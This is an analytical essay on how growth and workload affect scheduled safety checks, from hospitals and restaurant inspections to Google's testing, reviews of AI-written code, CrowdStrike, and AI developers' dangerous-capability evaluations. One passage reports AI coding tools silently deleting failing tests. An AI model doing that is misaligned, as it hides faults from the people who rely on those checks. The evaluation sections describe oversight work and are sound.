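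Injury figures are a poor way to detect missed checks. Suppose each inspection lowers a site's injury rate by 25%, and a company that used to inspect all its sites starts missing a fifth of them. Its overall injury rate would rise by only about 7%. In a company with 50 injuries a year, that is three or four more, which could easily be chance. Many checks also guard against rare disasters instead of everyday injuries. For example, missing a wing inspection at an airline does not raise the rate of back strains among its mechanics.

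Injuries can also appear to rise with growth when only the reporting has changed, because workers who fear for their jobs may hide minor injuries when business is bad and report them when it is good. Charles and colleagues checked for this by looking at severe injuries, which are harder to hide. These still rose after a price increase, but by only about 0.4% for a 10% price rise, with a confidence interval that almost reaches zero.

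Violation counts are a closer measure of adherence to scheduled checks, because a missed check can itself be a violation. But they also include faults unrelated to any schedule, such as an unguarded machine, and depend on how thoroughly inspectors look. If a boom leaves a regulator short of inspectors, they may find fewer violations while mines are committing more.

The MSHA records could support a more direct test because they identify the safety standard behind each violation. A researcher could select the standards that require regular examinations and tests, and check whether mines violate them more often after prices rise. Mines would also have to supply the number of examinations due, because a mine that opens new tunnels has more examinations to do and so more chances to miss one.

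## Measurements of workload, fatigue and near misses

Researchers in hospitals and restaurants have recorded work comparable to safety checks as it happened, whereas injury records from mines can't show what a tired inspector does during a check. These studies compare busy hours with quiet ones, or people who have had a lucky escape with people who haven't. None compares growing organisations with stable ones, so they can test only the later steps in the argument that growth weakens checks: that long hours make people skip or shorten safety tasks, that performance falls once slack runs out, and that lucky escapes make people tolerate more risk.

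### Hand-washing over a 12-hour shift

*The Impact of Time at Work and Time off From Work* (Dai, Milkman and colleagues, 2015) examines hand hygiene among 4,157 caregivers in 35 hospitals. Hospital staff should clean their hands each time they enter or leave a patient's room, and a missed wash normally leaves no record. These hospitals used badges that tracked each worker and sensors on the soap and sanitiser dispensers. According to The Pharmaceutical Journal, the system counted room visits of 20 seconds or longer, and 65% of the workers were nurses. The system recorded more than 13.7 million occasions for hand-washing, or about 3,300 per worker.

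Compliance fell by an average of 8.7 percentage points over a typical 12-hour shift. *The impact of time at work and time off from work* (2015), a summary on the US government patient-safety site AHRQ PSNet, reports compliance of about 43% in the first hour and 35% in the last. The findings are consistent with fatigue, since the decline was steeper when the work was more intense and compliance was higher after a longer break between shifts. People who had worked more hours in the previous week had both a steeper decline and a larger benefit from the break.

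Chance is unlikely to explain the decline. Even if each caregiver counted as a single observation, and their declines varied with a standard deviation of 30 points (an invented figure), the standard error would be only about half a point. But the study is observational, and work late in a shift may differ from work early in it. In Knowledge at Wharton's *When Taking a Break Could Mean Life or Death*, Milkman said that neither the time of day nor the particular shift explained the decline. Staff also knew that the system was monitoring them, so compliance may be lower where staff are not monitored.

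The study is relevant to missed steps, particularly in safety tasks that people do alongside their main job. A machine operator who should test a guard every morning is in a similar position to a nurse who should wash their hands, but a full-time inspector is not. Fatigue explains only a small part of the problem, because staff failed to wash their hands more than half the times they should have even in the first hour, when they were presumably freshest.

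Dai and her co-authors also estimated, less convincingly, that raising compliance by 8.7 points throughout the shift could prevent up to 1.2 million infections and 70,000 deaths a year in the United States. They relied on a Swiss study in which each additional point of compliance prevented 3.9 infections per 1,000 patients. At that rate, 8.7 points would prevent about 34 infections per 1,000 patients. Knowledge at Wharton reports that about one patient in 20, or 50 per 1,000, gets an infection in hospital. The increase would therefore prevent about two-thirds of hospital infections while staff still missed about half of their hand-washing occasions, which is hard to believe.

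### Restaurant inspections late in the day

Restaurant health inspectors are a closer match for aircraft or boiler inspectors, because inspection is their main job. In *How Scheduling Can Bias Quality Assessment*, Ibanez and Toffel (2020) analysed 12,017 food-safety inspections in Alaska, Lake County in Illinois and Camden County in New Jersey. According to an earlier draft, *Assessing the Quality of Quality Assessment* (Ibanez and Toffel, 2017), 86 inspectors carried out these inspections at 3,399 establishments.

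This study is also observational, but it compares the number of violations an inspector cited at a restaurant with the number the same inspector cited there on visits at other points in the working day. Differences between lenient and strict inspectors, or between clean and dirty restaurants, therefore can't produce the result. The table gives the estimates, with 95% intervals calculated from the published standard errors. Critical violations are those that contribute more directly to illness or injury.

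| Circumstance | Effect on all violations cited | Effect on critical violations cited |
|---|---|---|
| Each additional hour already spent inspecting that day | 3.7% fewer (1.6% to 5.8% fewer) | 2.9% fewer (5.7% fewer to no change) |
| Visit likely to run past the inspector's usual finishing time | 5.0% fewer (0.2% to 9.5% fewer) | 2.6% fewer (8.8% fewer to 4.1% more) |

Each hour an inspector had already worked shortened the next visit by about 3%, or two minutes of the average 63-minute visit, and inspectors also found fewer violations per hour. When a visit was likely to run late, they shortened it by about 4% but found violations at much the same pace. Ibanez and Toffel conclude that inspectors probably shortened these visits more to avoid working late than because they were tired. A manager could reduce the first effect by giving inspectors less work each day and the second by not scheduling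 long visits for late afternoon.

The evidence is weaker for critical violations, which matter most. In their draft, Ibanez and Toffel measured fatigue by the number of earlier inspections instead of the hours those inspections took, and found no clear effect on critical violations. The published estimate uses hours, and its confidence interval only just includes zero. In the draft, the effect of a possible late finish was also no longer statistically significant when they controlled for each hour of the day.

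Ibanez and Toffel considered whether inspectors might visit the dirtiest restaurants first. Restaurants with more violations on their previous inspection came very slightly later in the day, which would tend to hide a decline in citations. Inspectors also said that kitchens were more likely to get dirtier than cleaner as the day went on. A remaining weakness is that nobody reinspected the same kitchens straight afterwards. Ibanez and Toffel assume that inspectors overlook violations but never cite ones that don't exist. If some citations early in the day were mistaken or petty, part of the later decline would be harmless.

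The effect is also small. If an inspector went from two one-hour inspections a day to four, these estimates imply that the average inspection would find about 4% fewer violations, but the inspector would still find nearly twice as many in a day. A department that left half of its inspections undone would miss far more violations than one that asked each inspector to do twice as many inspections. This comparison applies only to ordinary working days, since fewer than 1% of the inspections in the study were an inspector's sixth or later of the day. It is weak evidence about the 72-hour weeks at the Kennedy Space Center or the seven-day weeks at SabreTech.

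The same data provide some evidence on whether new staff dilute experience. Inspectors cited roughly 0.1% more violations for each inspection they had already done during the study, or about 10% more for every 100 inspections, which suggests that they keep getting better at finding faults. But an inspector who had visited a restaurant before cited about 11% fewer violations there than one who hadn't. *A Tale of Repetition* (Jin and Lee, 2018) found something similar in Florida, where a new inspector reported 13–18% more violations than the previous inspector had on a second visit, probably because the new one paid closer attention.

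A growing organisation could therefore lose some accuracy because its recruits lack experience and gain some because they haven't seen the site before. It could get the gain without the loss by rotating its experienced inspectors between sites.

### Hospitals close to full

Hand-washing and restaurant inspections got worse gradually. Other kinds of work may hold up until there is no spare capacity and then deteriorate quickly. Kuntz, Mennicken and Scholtes (2015), in *Stress on the Ward*, argue that hospitals have such tipping points. Managers can cope with a rush of patients for a while, for example by calling in more staff. Once managers have exhausted these measures, nurses and doctors must ration their time, and stress makes them more likely to make mistakes.

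*Researchers identify the safety tipping point at which hospitals fail* (Cambridge Judge Business School, 2014) describes a study of discharge records from 2004 and 2005 for 82,280 patients in 256 clinical departments at 83 German hospitals. Each patient had one of six conditions with a high risk of death, including heart attack and congestive heart failure. The study found a severe tipping point in mortality at 92.5% bed occupancy.

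If there is such a threshold, a small increase in work can have a large effect. Suppose a 40-bed ward averages 32 patients, with random daily variation. It would have more than 37 patients, or 92.5% of its beds, on about 16% of days. If the average rose 6%, to 34, the ward would pass the threshold on about 27% of days. An annual average would hide most of this change, because the ward would still look only 85% full.

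Kuntz and his co-authors did not assign patients to full or half-empty wards. A bad winter might both fill a hospital and bring in sicker patients, so some of the additional deaths could have happened on a quiet ward too. The exact threshold is also uncertain, because risk that rises steeply but smoothly as a hospital fills can look much like a threshold. A maintenance hangar may have a different threshold, or none.

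*Past the Point of Speeding Up*, a study of 203 California hospitals, found that patients stayed longer as hospitals filled, up to a tipping point, after which hospitals discharged them early to relieve congestion. This supports the idea that staff change how they work when space runs out, but it doesn't replicate the German result on deaths.

In the capacity model described earlier, staff also complete every scheduled check until growth uses up the slack. However, neither hospital study measured whether staff completed their checks, and patients can die on a crowded ward for reasons other than a missed check, such as waiting too long for a doctor.

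### Judging a lucky escape

What inspectors have just seen also affects how hard they look. In the restaurant data, each violation at one establishment was followed by about 1.7% more citations at the next, and a faint effect remained three inspections later. If the previous restaurant had clearly got worse since its last inspection, the inspector cited about 8% more violations at the next one. Ibanez and Toffel separated the first inspection of the day from later ones and found that a night's rest made no noticeable difference. This suggests that inspectors look less hard after a run of clean inspections, which a safety inspector at a well-run company will often have.

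Normalisation of deviance also requires people to take comfort from an event that ought to worry them. Dillon and Tinsley (2008) tested this in experiments reported in *How Near-Misses Influence Decision Making Under Risk*. In one, students and people who worked for NASA rated a project manager whose decisions on a space mission had led to success, a near miss or failure. They rated the manager who had escaped failure by luck about as highly as the one who had succeeded, and much more highly than the one who had failed.

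In further experiments, people who knew about earlier near misses chose a riskier option more often than people who didn't. Dillon and Tinsley attribute this to a difference between the risk people calculate and the risk they feel, since a near miss can make a situation feel safer without changing the calculated odds of failure.

Some reassurance after a safe outcome is reasonable. Suppose a mechanic thinks the chance of an accident from skipping a check is equally likely to be 1% or 20%, which averages 10.5%. After one skipped check without an accident, the average should fall to about 9.5%. A mechanic who now regards skipping the check as safe has drawn far too strong a conclusion from one result. If the mechanic later finds that a crack had almost reached the point of failure, the estimate should go up.

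The experimenters decided who learned of a near miss, so these results are better evidence of cause and effect than the observational studies of hospitals and restaurants. They are relevant to whether people tolerate more risk after a lucky escape, which could lead them to accept missed checks or looser limits. But participants made only a few decisions about an invented situation in which nobody could get hurt. Real engineers have colleagues who can object and more time to examine what went wrong, though they also have deadlines and much longer runs of good luck.

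### Surveys of production pressure

Surveys can cover many more workplaces than badges or inspection records can. For *Multilevel Job Demands and Resources* (2020), Ghezzi, Probst and colleagues surveyed 1,375 employees of 33 small and medium-sized organisations in industries such as construction, transport and energy. Employees reported how often they took risks such as ignoring safety regulations, how heavy their workload was, and whether their organisation put production ahead of everything else.

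A one-point increase on the five-point workload scale was associated with a 0.31-point increase on the five-point scale of risky behaviour. Risky behaviour was more common in organisations where employees reported more production pressure, and less common where they thought managers valued safety. The link between workload and risky behaviour was weaker where that belief was stronger, so growth might do less harm under managers who make it clear that safety is a good enough reason to delay a job.

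Differences between organisations accounted for only 19% of the variation in risky behaviour. The rest was variation among people in the same organisation, who had the same senior managers. Production pressure and the perceived value of safety explained about two-thirds of the differences between organisations, or 13% of the total variation. The 13% figure is uncertain because only 33 organisations took part, and all had volunteered.

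Bunner, Prem and Korunka (2018), in *How Work Intensification Relates to Organization-Level Safety Performance*, studied work intensification, a continuing rise in demands. This is closer to growth than workload is, since workload can be heavy but steady. In a survey of 122 safety engineers and managers at Austrian companies, those who reported more intensification also reported poorer compliance with safety rules. But every company had one of the highest accident rates in the country, so the sample was selected on the outcome. Respondents also answered during safety consultations, when they had reason to look for an explanation of their accidents.

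Both surveys collected answers only once, so they can't show whether heavier workloads came before the risky behaviour. An employee who ignores the rules and causes a breakdown may have more work as a result. People who are unhappy at work might also answer every question more negatively. If unhappiness had a correlation of 0.5 with both reported workload and reported risk-taking, it would by itself create a correlation of 0.25 between the two. Ghezzi and colleagues found a correlation of 0.32. They tested statistically for this bias and found little sign of it, but the test can't replace an independent record of what employees did. Repeated surveys combined with inspection logs would be much more convincing.

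### From company growth to individual workload

The strongest evidence links long or intense hours to missed steps in secondary tasks, because Dai and her co-authors had automatic records of millions of actions. There is also fairly good evidence that longer working days lead to less thorough inspections, although the effect is small and less certain for dangerous faults. The evidence for a threshold is suggestive but concerns deaths rather than missed checks. Experiments support the idea that people judge risks more leniently after a lucky escape, but they don't show how much this changes routine inspection over several years.

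The first step, that company growth increases each person's workload, is still mostly an assumption. If a company doubles both its work and its number of inspectors, each inspector has no more to do. One of the few measurements comes from the study of metal prices and mine safety, in which hours per employee rose by about 0.9% after a 10% price increase, or about four minutes in an eight-hour day. If four more minutes of work affected a mine inspector as they would a restaurant inspector, the last inspection of the day would find about 0.3% fewer faults.

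Growth as fast as ValuJet's could add much more than four minutes. But the rise in flights per mechanic at one low-cost airline doesn't establish how much more work each mechanic had. Rosters and job cards would show how many checks each inspector did per day before, during and after an expansion, and how long each check took. Many companies must already have these records, since they need them to pay staff and prove the work was done.

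## Growth and testing in software organisations

Software companies' tools already log who checked each change and when, and these records would show how growth affects each inspector's workload. Most of the companies' checks fall due when somebody changes the code, so the number due depends on how much code people write.

### Checks that block a release

A programmer who wants to change a shared program usually submits the edits as a pull request, a proposal that others can examine before the edits join the main code. In code review, a colleague reads the edits, comments on them and approves or rejects them. A server runs automated tests, which feed the program known inputs and compare the results with the expected ones. Once the change is in the main code, the company can release it in stages, starting with its own staff or a small group of customers, and stop if something breaks.

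Many companies set up their development tools to block a software change until it is approved and passes its tests. Submitting the change triggers these checks, so nobody can forget them. At Boeing's Renton factory, by contrast, the inspection of the door plug depended on a worker recording that someone had opened it.

Staff still decide what the check covers. They can delete a failing test, tell the system to skip it, or exempt some kinds of change from approval. AI tools can do this too. In the foreword to DORA's *State of AI-assisted Software Development* (2025), a survey report from a Google Cloud research programme, Gene Kim mentions silently deleted tests among the problems he has seen with AI coding. Reviewers can also receive more requests than they can review properly. One with 40 waiting can approve them all without reading them, and the log will still record 40 reviews completed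 on time.

### Why test runs can grow with the square of staff

*Taming Google-Scale Continuous Testing* (Memon, Gao and colleagues, 2017) describes the system that tests most of Google's code, which then came to about two billion lines. The system ran about 150 million tests on an average day. Google had once tried to test every change separately, but the computing power this required grew quadratically, because the rate of changes and the number of tests were each growing roughly linearly and the number of test runs depends on the two multiplied together.

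Memon and colleagues don't relate this to the number of staff, but it is reasonable to assume that more programmers write more changes and more tests. Suppose a company has n programmers, each of whom submits c changes a day and maintains t tests, and each change triggers a fraction p of all the company's tests. Then:

test runs per day = (c × n) × (p × t × n) = p × c × t × n²

If a company has 100 programmers who each make two changes a day, has 50 tests per programmer, and runs 10% of its tests on each change, it runs 500 tests on each of 200 changes, or 100,000 test runs a day. If it triples its staff to 300 and the other rates stay the same, it runs 1,500 tests on each of 600 changes, or 900,000 test runs a day, which is three times as many per programmer. Even a 10% increase in staff means 21% more test runs.

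An airline that triples its fleet has about three times as many inspections to do, because a new aircraft doesn't add inspections to the old ones. A software company's test runs can grow faster than its staff, because more staff make more changes and write more tests, and each change may trigger a fixed fraction of all the tests. The company can bring this growth closer to the airline's by dividing its code into independent parts. If each change triggers a fixed number of tests instead, tripling the staff only triples the test runs. But much of Google's code depends on other code, and some changes affected millions of tests.

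When a company grows, its capacity for automated testing should catch up sooner than its capacity for human inspection, because it can buy servers faster than it can train inspectors. Google's main difficulty was that testing every change cost too much.

### The tests Google stopped running

Google responded by testing changes in batches. At busy times the system collected changes for about 45 minutes and then ran each affected test once, on the latest change that affected it. Memon and colleagues give an average rate of one change a second, which would put 2,700 changes in a batch. However, they analysed about 500,000 changes over 29 days, which implies closer to 540 per batch.

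Batching saved a lot of computing but delayed the results. A programmer had to wait for at least one batch to learn that a change had broken something, and infrastructure failures sometimes stretched the delay to nine hours. When a test failed, any change in the batch that affected it could be at fault. For an average change, 43% of the affected tests did not run on that version of the code. Most of these were presumably postponed to a later change in the batch, which is closer to extending the interval between checks than to missing one. The system skipped another 7%, for example because the tests were too large or someone had marked them for exclusion.

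Memon and colleagues then looked for tests that Google could run less often. Of about 5.6 million tests in a month of 2016 data, 91% passed at least once and never failed. Some of the others were flaky, meaning they could pass or fail on the same code for reasons such as a slow server. Excluding the flaky tests, only 1.23% of tests had detected a programmer breaking or fixing something. Tests more than ten steps away from the changed code in the chain of dependencies hardly ever broke.

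A month without a failure is weak evidence that a test is unnecessary. A test that catches a serious fault once every two years on average has about a 96% chance of catching nothing in any given month. Google could get better evidence by applying a rule for selecting tests to old results and counting the failures the rule would have missed. Slides from Google report that 96% of code changes did not alter any test result, and that for the rest, a perfect algorithm could have skipped more than 98% of the selected tests and still found every altered result. Such an algorithm would need hindsight. *Assessing Transition-based Test Selection Algorithms at Google* (Leong, Singh and colleagues, 2019) examined more realistic ones.

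According to the same slides, flaky tests caused 84% of switches from pass to fail. That is about five false alarms for every real one, and programmers who see so many may well start to ignore failures.

*Speculative Testing at Google with Transition Prediction*, a more recent paper, estimates that demand for testing would still grow by a double-digit percentage every year if Google did nothing to restrain it. Google skips some tests before programmers submit a change and tests many versions together afterwards. The tests that can block a change are therefore only part of the full set, and a faulty change can enter the shared code before every relevant test has run.

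### AI-written code and human reviewers

AI tools now let programmers produce code much faster, but companies can't hire human reviewers as quickly as they can buy servers. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at a mid-sized software company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer set a goal of using AI to double merged pull requests per engineer within a year.

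| Measure | Before | By April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Monthly pull requests per active developer | 21.2 | 44.3 |
| Share with any human review | 89% | 68% |
| Share with a written comment from a human reviewer | About 39% | About 21% |
| Share with an automated AI review | About 19% | About 84% |
| Share merged | 91% | 85% |

The 2.09-fold increase in the first row is based on the 564 developers who were active for at least three months, and He and colleagues attribute only part of it to AI. Their main estimate of AI's effect is a 1.46-fold increase, which is uncertain because developers chose when to start using the tools and how heavily to use them.

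The company's pull requests increased 3.1-fold while its reviewers increased 1.5-fold, so each reviewer had about twice as many to handle. If the totals cover the same people, the number of active developers grew by about 48% (3.1/2.09 = 1.48, where 2.09 is the growth in pull requests per developer), almost exactly as fast as the number of reviewers. Staff growth alone would therefore have left each reviewer about as busy as before. The extra load came from higher output per developer, which is more like an airline flying each aircraft more often than one enlarging its fleet.

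The percentages understate the growth in code that went without human review. Of every 100 pull requests before the increase, 11 had no human review. By April 2026 there were 310 pull requests for every 100 before, and about 99 of them had no human review, a ninefold increase. The number with written comments also rose, from 39 to about 65, but much more slowly than the number of pull requests.

Some of this was deliberate. Late in the study, managers decided that some changes didn't need a human reviewer, and the company began sending them through AI review and automatic approval. The remaining human reviews are better evidence that checks became less thorough. The median reviewer commented on about three changes a month throughout the study, while the number they approved without comment roughly doubled. Oliva and Sterman's theory of shorter checks would predict this pattern, although a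 reviewer may also read good code carefully and have nothing to add. He et al. did not measure how long reviewers spent reading, which would be a more direct test.

Other companies seem to have accepted delays instead. Fiona Chen and James Stratton studied more than 700 software companies, according to UA.News' *AI agents increased code volume, not software releases*. After the companies introduced AI agents, requests to merge code rose by 23% and the average time to merge them rose by 49%. Comments per request rose by 35%, and reviewers asked for changes nearly twice as often. The share of employees who reviewed code rose by 14%, so if staff numbers stayed the same, each reviewer had about 8% more requests. Reviewers may be able to examine code more closely when their load grows by that much, but not when it doubles. Differences between the companies' rules could also explain the contrast.

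Evidence from AI developers is mixed. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) covers public code from 224 organisations, including 179 prominent AI developers. People other than the author reviewed about 80% of pull requests that had no sign of AI use, a share that hardly changed from early 2024. The median gap in review rates between these and AI-assisted pull requests was 8.1 percentage points, but it disappeared after adjustment for how much each contributor submitted. Human review was much rarer for contributors the study calls "fleet operators", which suggests one person running many AI agents. The share of their pull requests that received human review fell from about 50% to below 30%, or to about 40% among continuously active projects. These contributors already had less review before such agents came into use, so AI can't explain the whole gap.

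In open-source projects, where volunteers often review code, *On Autopilot?* (2026) found that most pull requests written by a person with AI help closed without explicit review. But *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* (2026) found that pull requests from four of five AI agents drew more comments on average than human ones, even though projects merged them faster. He and colleagues similarly found that AI-written changes were about as likely to get human review as other changes by the same author in the same month. Human review at the company therefore fell for code in general, as one would expect if reviewers were short of time.

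### What a flat revert rate shows

Programmers revert a change when they undo it after merging, often because it broke something. At He and colleagues' company, the share of pull requests that were reverts fell slightly as human review declined. In the week or two after merging an AI-written change, developers were no more likely to follow it with a bug fix than with a new feature. Both measures should have worsened if reviewers had suddenly started letting through large amounts of obviously broken code.

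Revert rates could easily miss smaller or slower damage. In a hypothetical example, 20 of every 1,000 changes are faulty and reviewers catch half, so 10 get through. If hurried reviewers catch only five, 15 get through, which is 50% more. But suppose programmers revert only a fifth of the faulty changes that get through and fix the rest another way. If they also revert 20 changes per 1,000 for unrelated reasons, the revert rate rises only from 2.2% to 2.3%. Some faults also take months to appear, and code that becomes harder to maintain may never cause a revert.

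Bug fixes per developer grew about 2.6 times at the level of AI use in April 2026, compared with 1.8 times for all pull requests. Developers may have been fixing new faults in AI-written code, or using time saved by AI to fix old ones. He and colleagues couldn't tell which, because they had no records of when each fault first appeared.

A flat revert rate also doesn't prove that automated review is as good as human review. Human reviewers may have caught few serious faults, so losing some of their reviews would do little harm. Having people re-review a random sample of changes, without knowing who or what had approved each one, would help to test whether the two are equally good. The merge rate is even less informative about quality, since a more lenient reviewer merges more changes. It fell a little here, as the unmerged share grew from 9% to 15%.

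### AI use and delivery stability

DORA surveyed nearly 5,000 technology workers in June and July 2025 about their use of AI and how well their software releases went. More AI use was associated with both faster delivery and more instability, which DORA measures by the share of releases that need immediate repair and the share that are unplanned responses to an incident. These measures cover some harm that reverts don't, such as faults that programmers fix with a new release.

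DORA's 2024 survey linked AI use with slower delivery and less stability, so the speed result reversed within a year. Harvey and DeBellis (2025), in *Announcing the 2025 DORA Report*, argue that more changes lead to instability when teams lack strong automated tests and fast feedback. Harvey, who leads DORA, also told TechTarget that there is always pressure to move faster and that stability comes second, in effect attributing the instability to production pressure.

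The survey doesn't show that AI use causes instability or that weaker checks are the reason. Respondents reported on their own teams, and teams with fragile software might adopt AI more eagerly in the hope of fixing it. A later DORA report, from June 2026, predicts that testing and approval will become bottlenecks when programmers write code much faster, according to *「生成AIは失敗だった？」 コーディング／開発現場で生産性が下がる3つの理由* (@IT, 2026, in Japanese). The DORA report describes this as part of a temporary dip that companies should budget for.

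Data from CircleCI, which sells automated testing, give some support to the idea that the strain is temporary. Early in 2026 only 70.8% of test runs on the main version of customers' code succeeded, the lowest rate in five years, according to Thoughtworks, a software consultancy. *Your AI software factory has an inventory problem* (Confident Commit, 2026), from CircleCI's newsletter, reports that the rate had recovered by August, even though teams were running more checks each time. These figures don't measure adherence, because a test that fails has still been run, and CircleCI has a commercial interest in the subject. But they are a reason not to assume that a fall in 2025 or early 2026 will last.

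### The CrowdStrike outage

A company can also test its software thoroughly but barely check the updates it sends to customers by a faster route. On 19 July 2024, an update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million Windows devices, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *CrowdStrike Shares How a Rapid Response Content Update Caused Global Outage* (2024). The crash affected airlines, banks and hospitals, among others.

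CrowdStrike sent its customers' computers new versions of its sensor, the program that watches for attacks. It also sent small files that specified new attacks for the sensor to look for, and it could send these out much faster. The company's *Preliminary Post Incident Review (PIR)* (2024) and *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) describe the checks on each kind of update.

| Check | Sensor feature released in February 2024 | Update of 19 July 2024 |
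|---|---|---|
| Automated and manual tests | Passed | Not required |
| Stress test | Passed in March | Not repeated |
| Content Validator, a program that checks the small files | Not applicable | Passed because of a logic error |
| Staged rollout | Yes, starting inside CrowdStrike | No |

The new feature's definition listed 21 inputs, but the sensor's code supplied only 20. The tests missed this because they used a wildcard, which accepts any value, for the last input, so the sensor never had to read it. One of the files sent on 19 July required a specific value there, so the sensor tried to read a value that didn't exist and crashed the computer. The Content Validator had checked the file as if all 21 inputs would be present. CrowdStrike withdrew the update after 78 minutes.

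This was a coverage gap, because CrowdStrike had never extended its staged rollout to the small files. The company also relied too much on past success. Staff released the update partly because the feature had passed its March test and four earlier files had worked. All four used the wildcard, so they could not show what would happen without it, much as warm launches could not show how the shuttle's O-rings would behave in the cold. But this was not normalisation of deviance as Vaughan describes it, because CrowdStrike's staff did not knowingly accept the mismatch.

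CrowdStrike did not attribute the outage to growth in any of the six findings in its analysis. A company of constant size could create the same gap by adding a faster way to send updates.

CrowdStrike corrected the number of inputs and made the sensor check that an input exists before reading it. It also began testing each field without a wildcard, and testing every new file before release. New files now go to a small group of computers first and reach more only if no problems appear. Customers also have more control over when they receive them. If the first group had contained 1% of the affected devices and CrowdStrike had stopped there, about 85,000 would have crashed instead of 8.5 million. However, releasing files in stages means that most customers wait longer for protection against a new attack, the delay that the faster route was meant to avoid.

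## Records of scheduled evaluations at AI developers

Companies that develop the most capable AI models test them for abilities that could help someone cause a catastrophe. In these dangerous-capability evaluations, testers give a model tasks related to, for example, making biological weapons, breaking into computer systems or doing AI research on its own. Managers use the results to decide whether to release the model and what safeguards it needs. Some developers have promised to run these evaluations at set intervals or before each release, which makes them scheduled safety checks.

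### Why a good evaluation takes time

A low score may mean that the model can't do a task, or that the testers didn't draw out its full ability. Developers use the term elicitation for drawing out that ability. Testers can ask the model to reason step by step before it answers (chain-of-thought prompting), or let it try a task several times and keep the best attempt (best-of-N sampling). If a model solves a task on 10% of independent attempts, it has about a 65% chance of solving it at least once in ten attempts (1 − 0.9^10). A tester who allows only one attempt will probably conclude that the model can't do the task.

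Testers also have to give the model suitable tools, read transcripts to find out why it failed, correct the set-up and run the test again. Each round can reveal another problem. A rushed evaluation, like a rushed wing inspection, therefore tends to make its subject look safer than it is.

### Growth at four developers

OpenAI had about 770 employees in November 2023, and The New York Times put the number above 1,700 in September 2024. OpenAI told CNBC in June 2025 that its annualised revenue had reached $10 billion, up from about $5.5 billion the year before. Anthropic reported that its annualised revenue rose from about $1 billion at the start of 2025 to more than $5 billion by August. Elon Musk's xAI was founded only in 2023. All three companies have grown much faster than Eurostat's threshold for high growth.

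Google was already very large, and the headcount of its parent company, Alphabet, barely changed during 2024, rising from 182,502 to 183,323 while revenue grew by 14%. The teams that build Google's Gemini models may well have grown faster than the company as a whole. These figures don't list safety evaluation staff separately, so they can't show whether testing capacity fell behind.

### Three days late at Anthropic

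Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, has a voluntary framework for managing catastrophic risks called the Responsible Scaling Policy. In October 2024 it reviewed its first year under the policy and disclosed four shortfalls, which Anthropic (2026) still lists on its page of policy updates:

- It finished its latest evaluations three days after the three-month interval had ended.
- Some evaluations lacked basic elicitation techniques, such as best-of-N sampling or chain-of-thought prompting.
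- It had replaced the tasks that the policy named for testing autonomy without updating the policy.
- It had not designed its evaluations in one area to establish the safety margin that the policy required.

The three-day delay was about 3% of the interval between evaluations. US commuter pilots can take a check up to a month late and still count as on time, so the delay alone is trivial. The missing elicitation could matter much more, because the evaluation might have missed a dangerous ability without it. Anthropic considered the risk of substantial under-elicitation low and had recorded the limitations in an internal report.

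Anthropic said the delay had allowed its teams to improve their elicitation, and it lengthened the interval between evaluations to six months to avoid rushed, lower-quality work. According to the changelog in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the three-month schedule had forced teams to prioritise frequent evaluations over more comprehensive ones and better methods. This is a good reason for an extension if the alternative is tests too weak to detect anything.

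Anthropic could instead have kept the interval and hired more evaluators. Its explanation shows that staff were short of time, not that models change slowly enough to go six months without a full assessment. The same objection applies to Alaska Airlines' interval extensions. Anthropic also changed the rule soon after failing to meet it, when a company has the strongest incentive to find the old rule unreasonable.

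The effect of the extension depends on how fast effective compute grows, because the policy also required an assessment after a fourfold increase. Effective compute is the computing power used in training, adjusted for more efficient methods. In an example elsewhere in the policy, Anthropic supposes that it grows ninefold a year. At that rate a fourfold increase takes about 7.6 months, so the six-month limit would come first. Effective compute would have to grow more than sixteenfold a year to trigger an assessment before the six-month limit.

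### Risk Reports every three to six months

Anthropic rewrote the policy in February 2026 and now has to publish a Risk Report every three to six months that covers its models and safeguards together. It must also publish a separate analysis when it releases a model significantly more capable than those it has already analysed, or within 30 days of deciding that a model it uses internally poses significantly greater risks.

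Anthropic appears to have kept to this six-month schedule so far. Its first *Risk Report* (2026), for February, came out under a policy that took effect on 24 February, so it was presumably published between the 24th and the 28th. The second *Risk Report* (2026), for August, followed on 14 August, 10 to 14 days before the six months would have run out.

Since July 2026, an Anthropic report may describe the situation on a "coverage date" up to 30 days before publication. The August report covered the period to 15 July, exactly 30 days before publication and so the full gap allowed, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026). Anthropic introduced the coverage date so that staff could write a thorough report without adding changes at short notice, but it can also delay public disclosure of problems. If Anthropic used the full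 time allowed, a report might not cover an event on the day after one coverage date until about seven months later.

Even so, Anthropic was short of time when it finished the report. It had its Mythos 5 model review the section on misalignment, the risk that a model acts against its developers' intentions. The review took 24 minutes and produced three criticisms, including that part of the section was more reassuring than the full record supported. Anthropic called the criticisms fair and said that two of them would have been worth addressing in more detail with more time. It could have waited at least ten days without exceeding six months, but would also have had to choose a later coverage date and update the report to match.

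When safety tests are tied to a release, a developer can leave out some of them for a model it keeps for its own staff without missing a scheduled check. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reports that Anthropic has an internal model that appears to be more powerful than its Mythos models and does not plan to release it. The Next Web adds that this model has not been through the full set of pre-release evaluations. The August report does, however, assess its risks.

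Anthropic also promises in its policy to have a third party review, about once a year, whether the company followed its main procedures. The October 2024 version contained the same promise, so the first review should have been due around the end of 2025. Anthropic's page of policy updates, which runs to May 2026, doesn't mention one. The company may still have commissioned one, because the policy doesn't require it to publish the review.

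METR (2026), an outside organisation that evaluates AI models, reviewed the February report's section on automated research and expected Anthropic to revise the public version afterwards. It reviewed the risk assessment but did not assess compliance with procedures. The blogger thezvi (2026) points out in *Anthropic Risk Report* that Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, which oversees the company, can request an outside review of any Risk Report but had not requested one for August.

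### Deadlines on the safety roadmap

In its Frontier Safety Roadmap, Anthropic (2026) publishes target dates for improving its safeguards and logs every change. An archive, *Previous goals* (Anthropic, 2026), keeps the original wording of former goals. Most of the goals are projects rather than recurring checks, but the roadmap and archive form an unusually complete record of how a developer treats its own safety deadlines.

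| Goal | First target date | Recorded outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Report on data retention | 1 April 2026 | Completed 29 March |
| Start ambitious security projects | 1 April 2026 | Completed by 2 April |
| First phase of a study of extreme security | 15 May 2026 | Moved to 30 September and completed then |
| Proposals for policymakers | 1 July 2026 | Considered complete as of 8 July |
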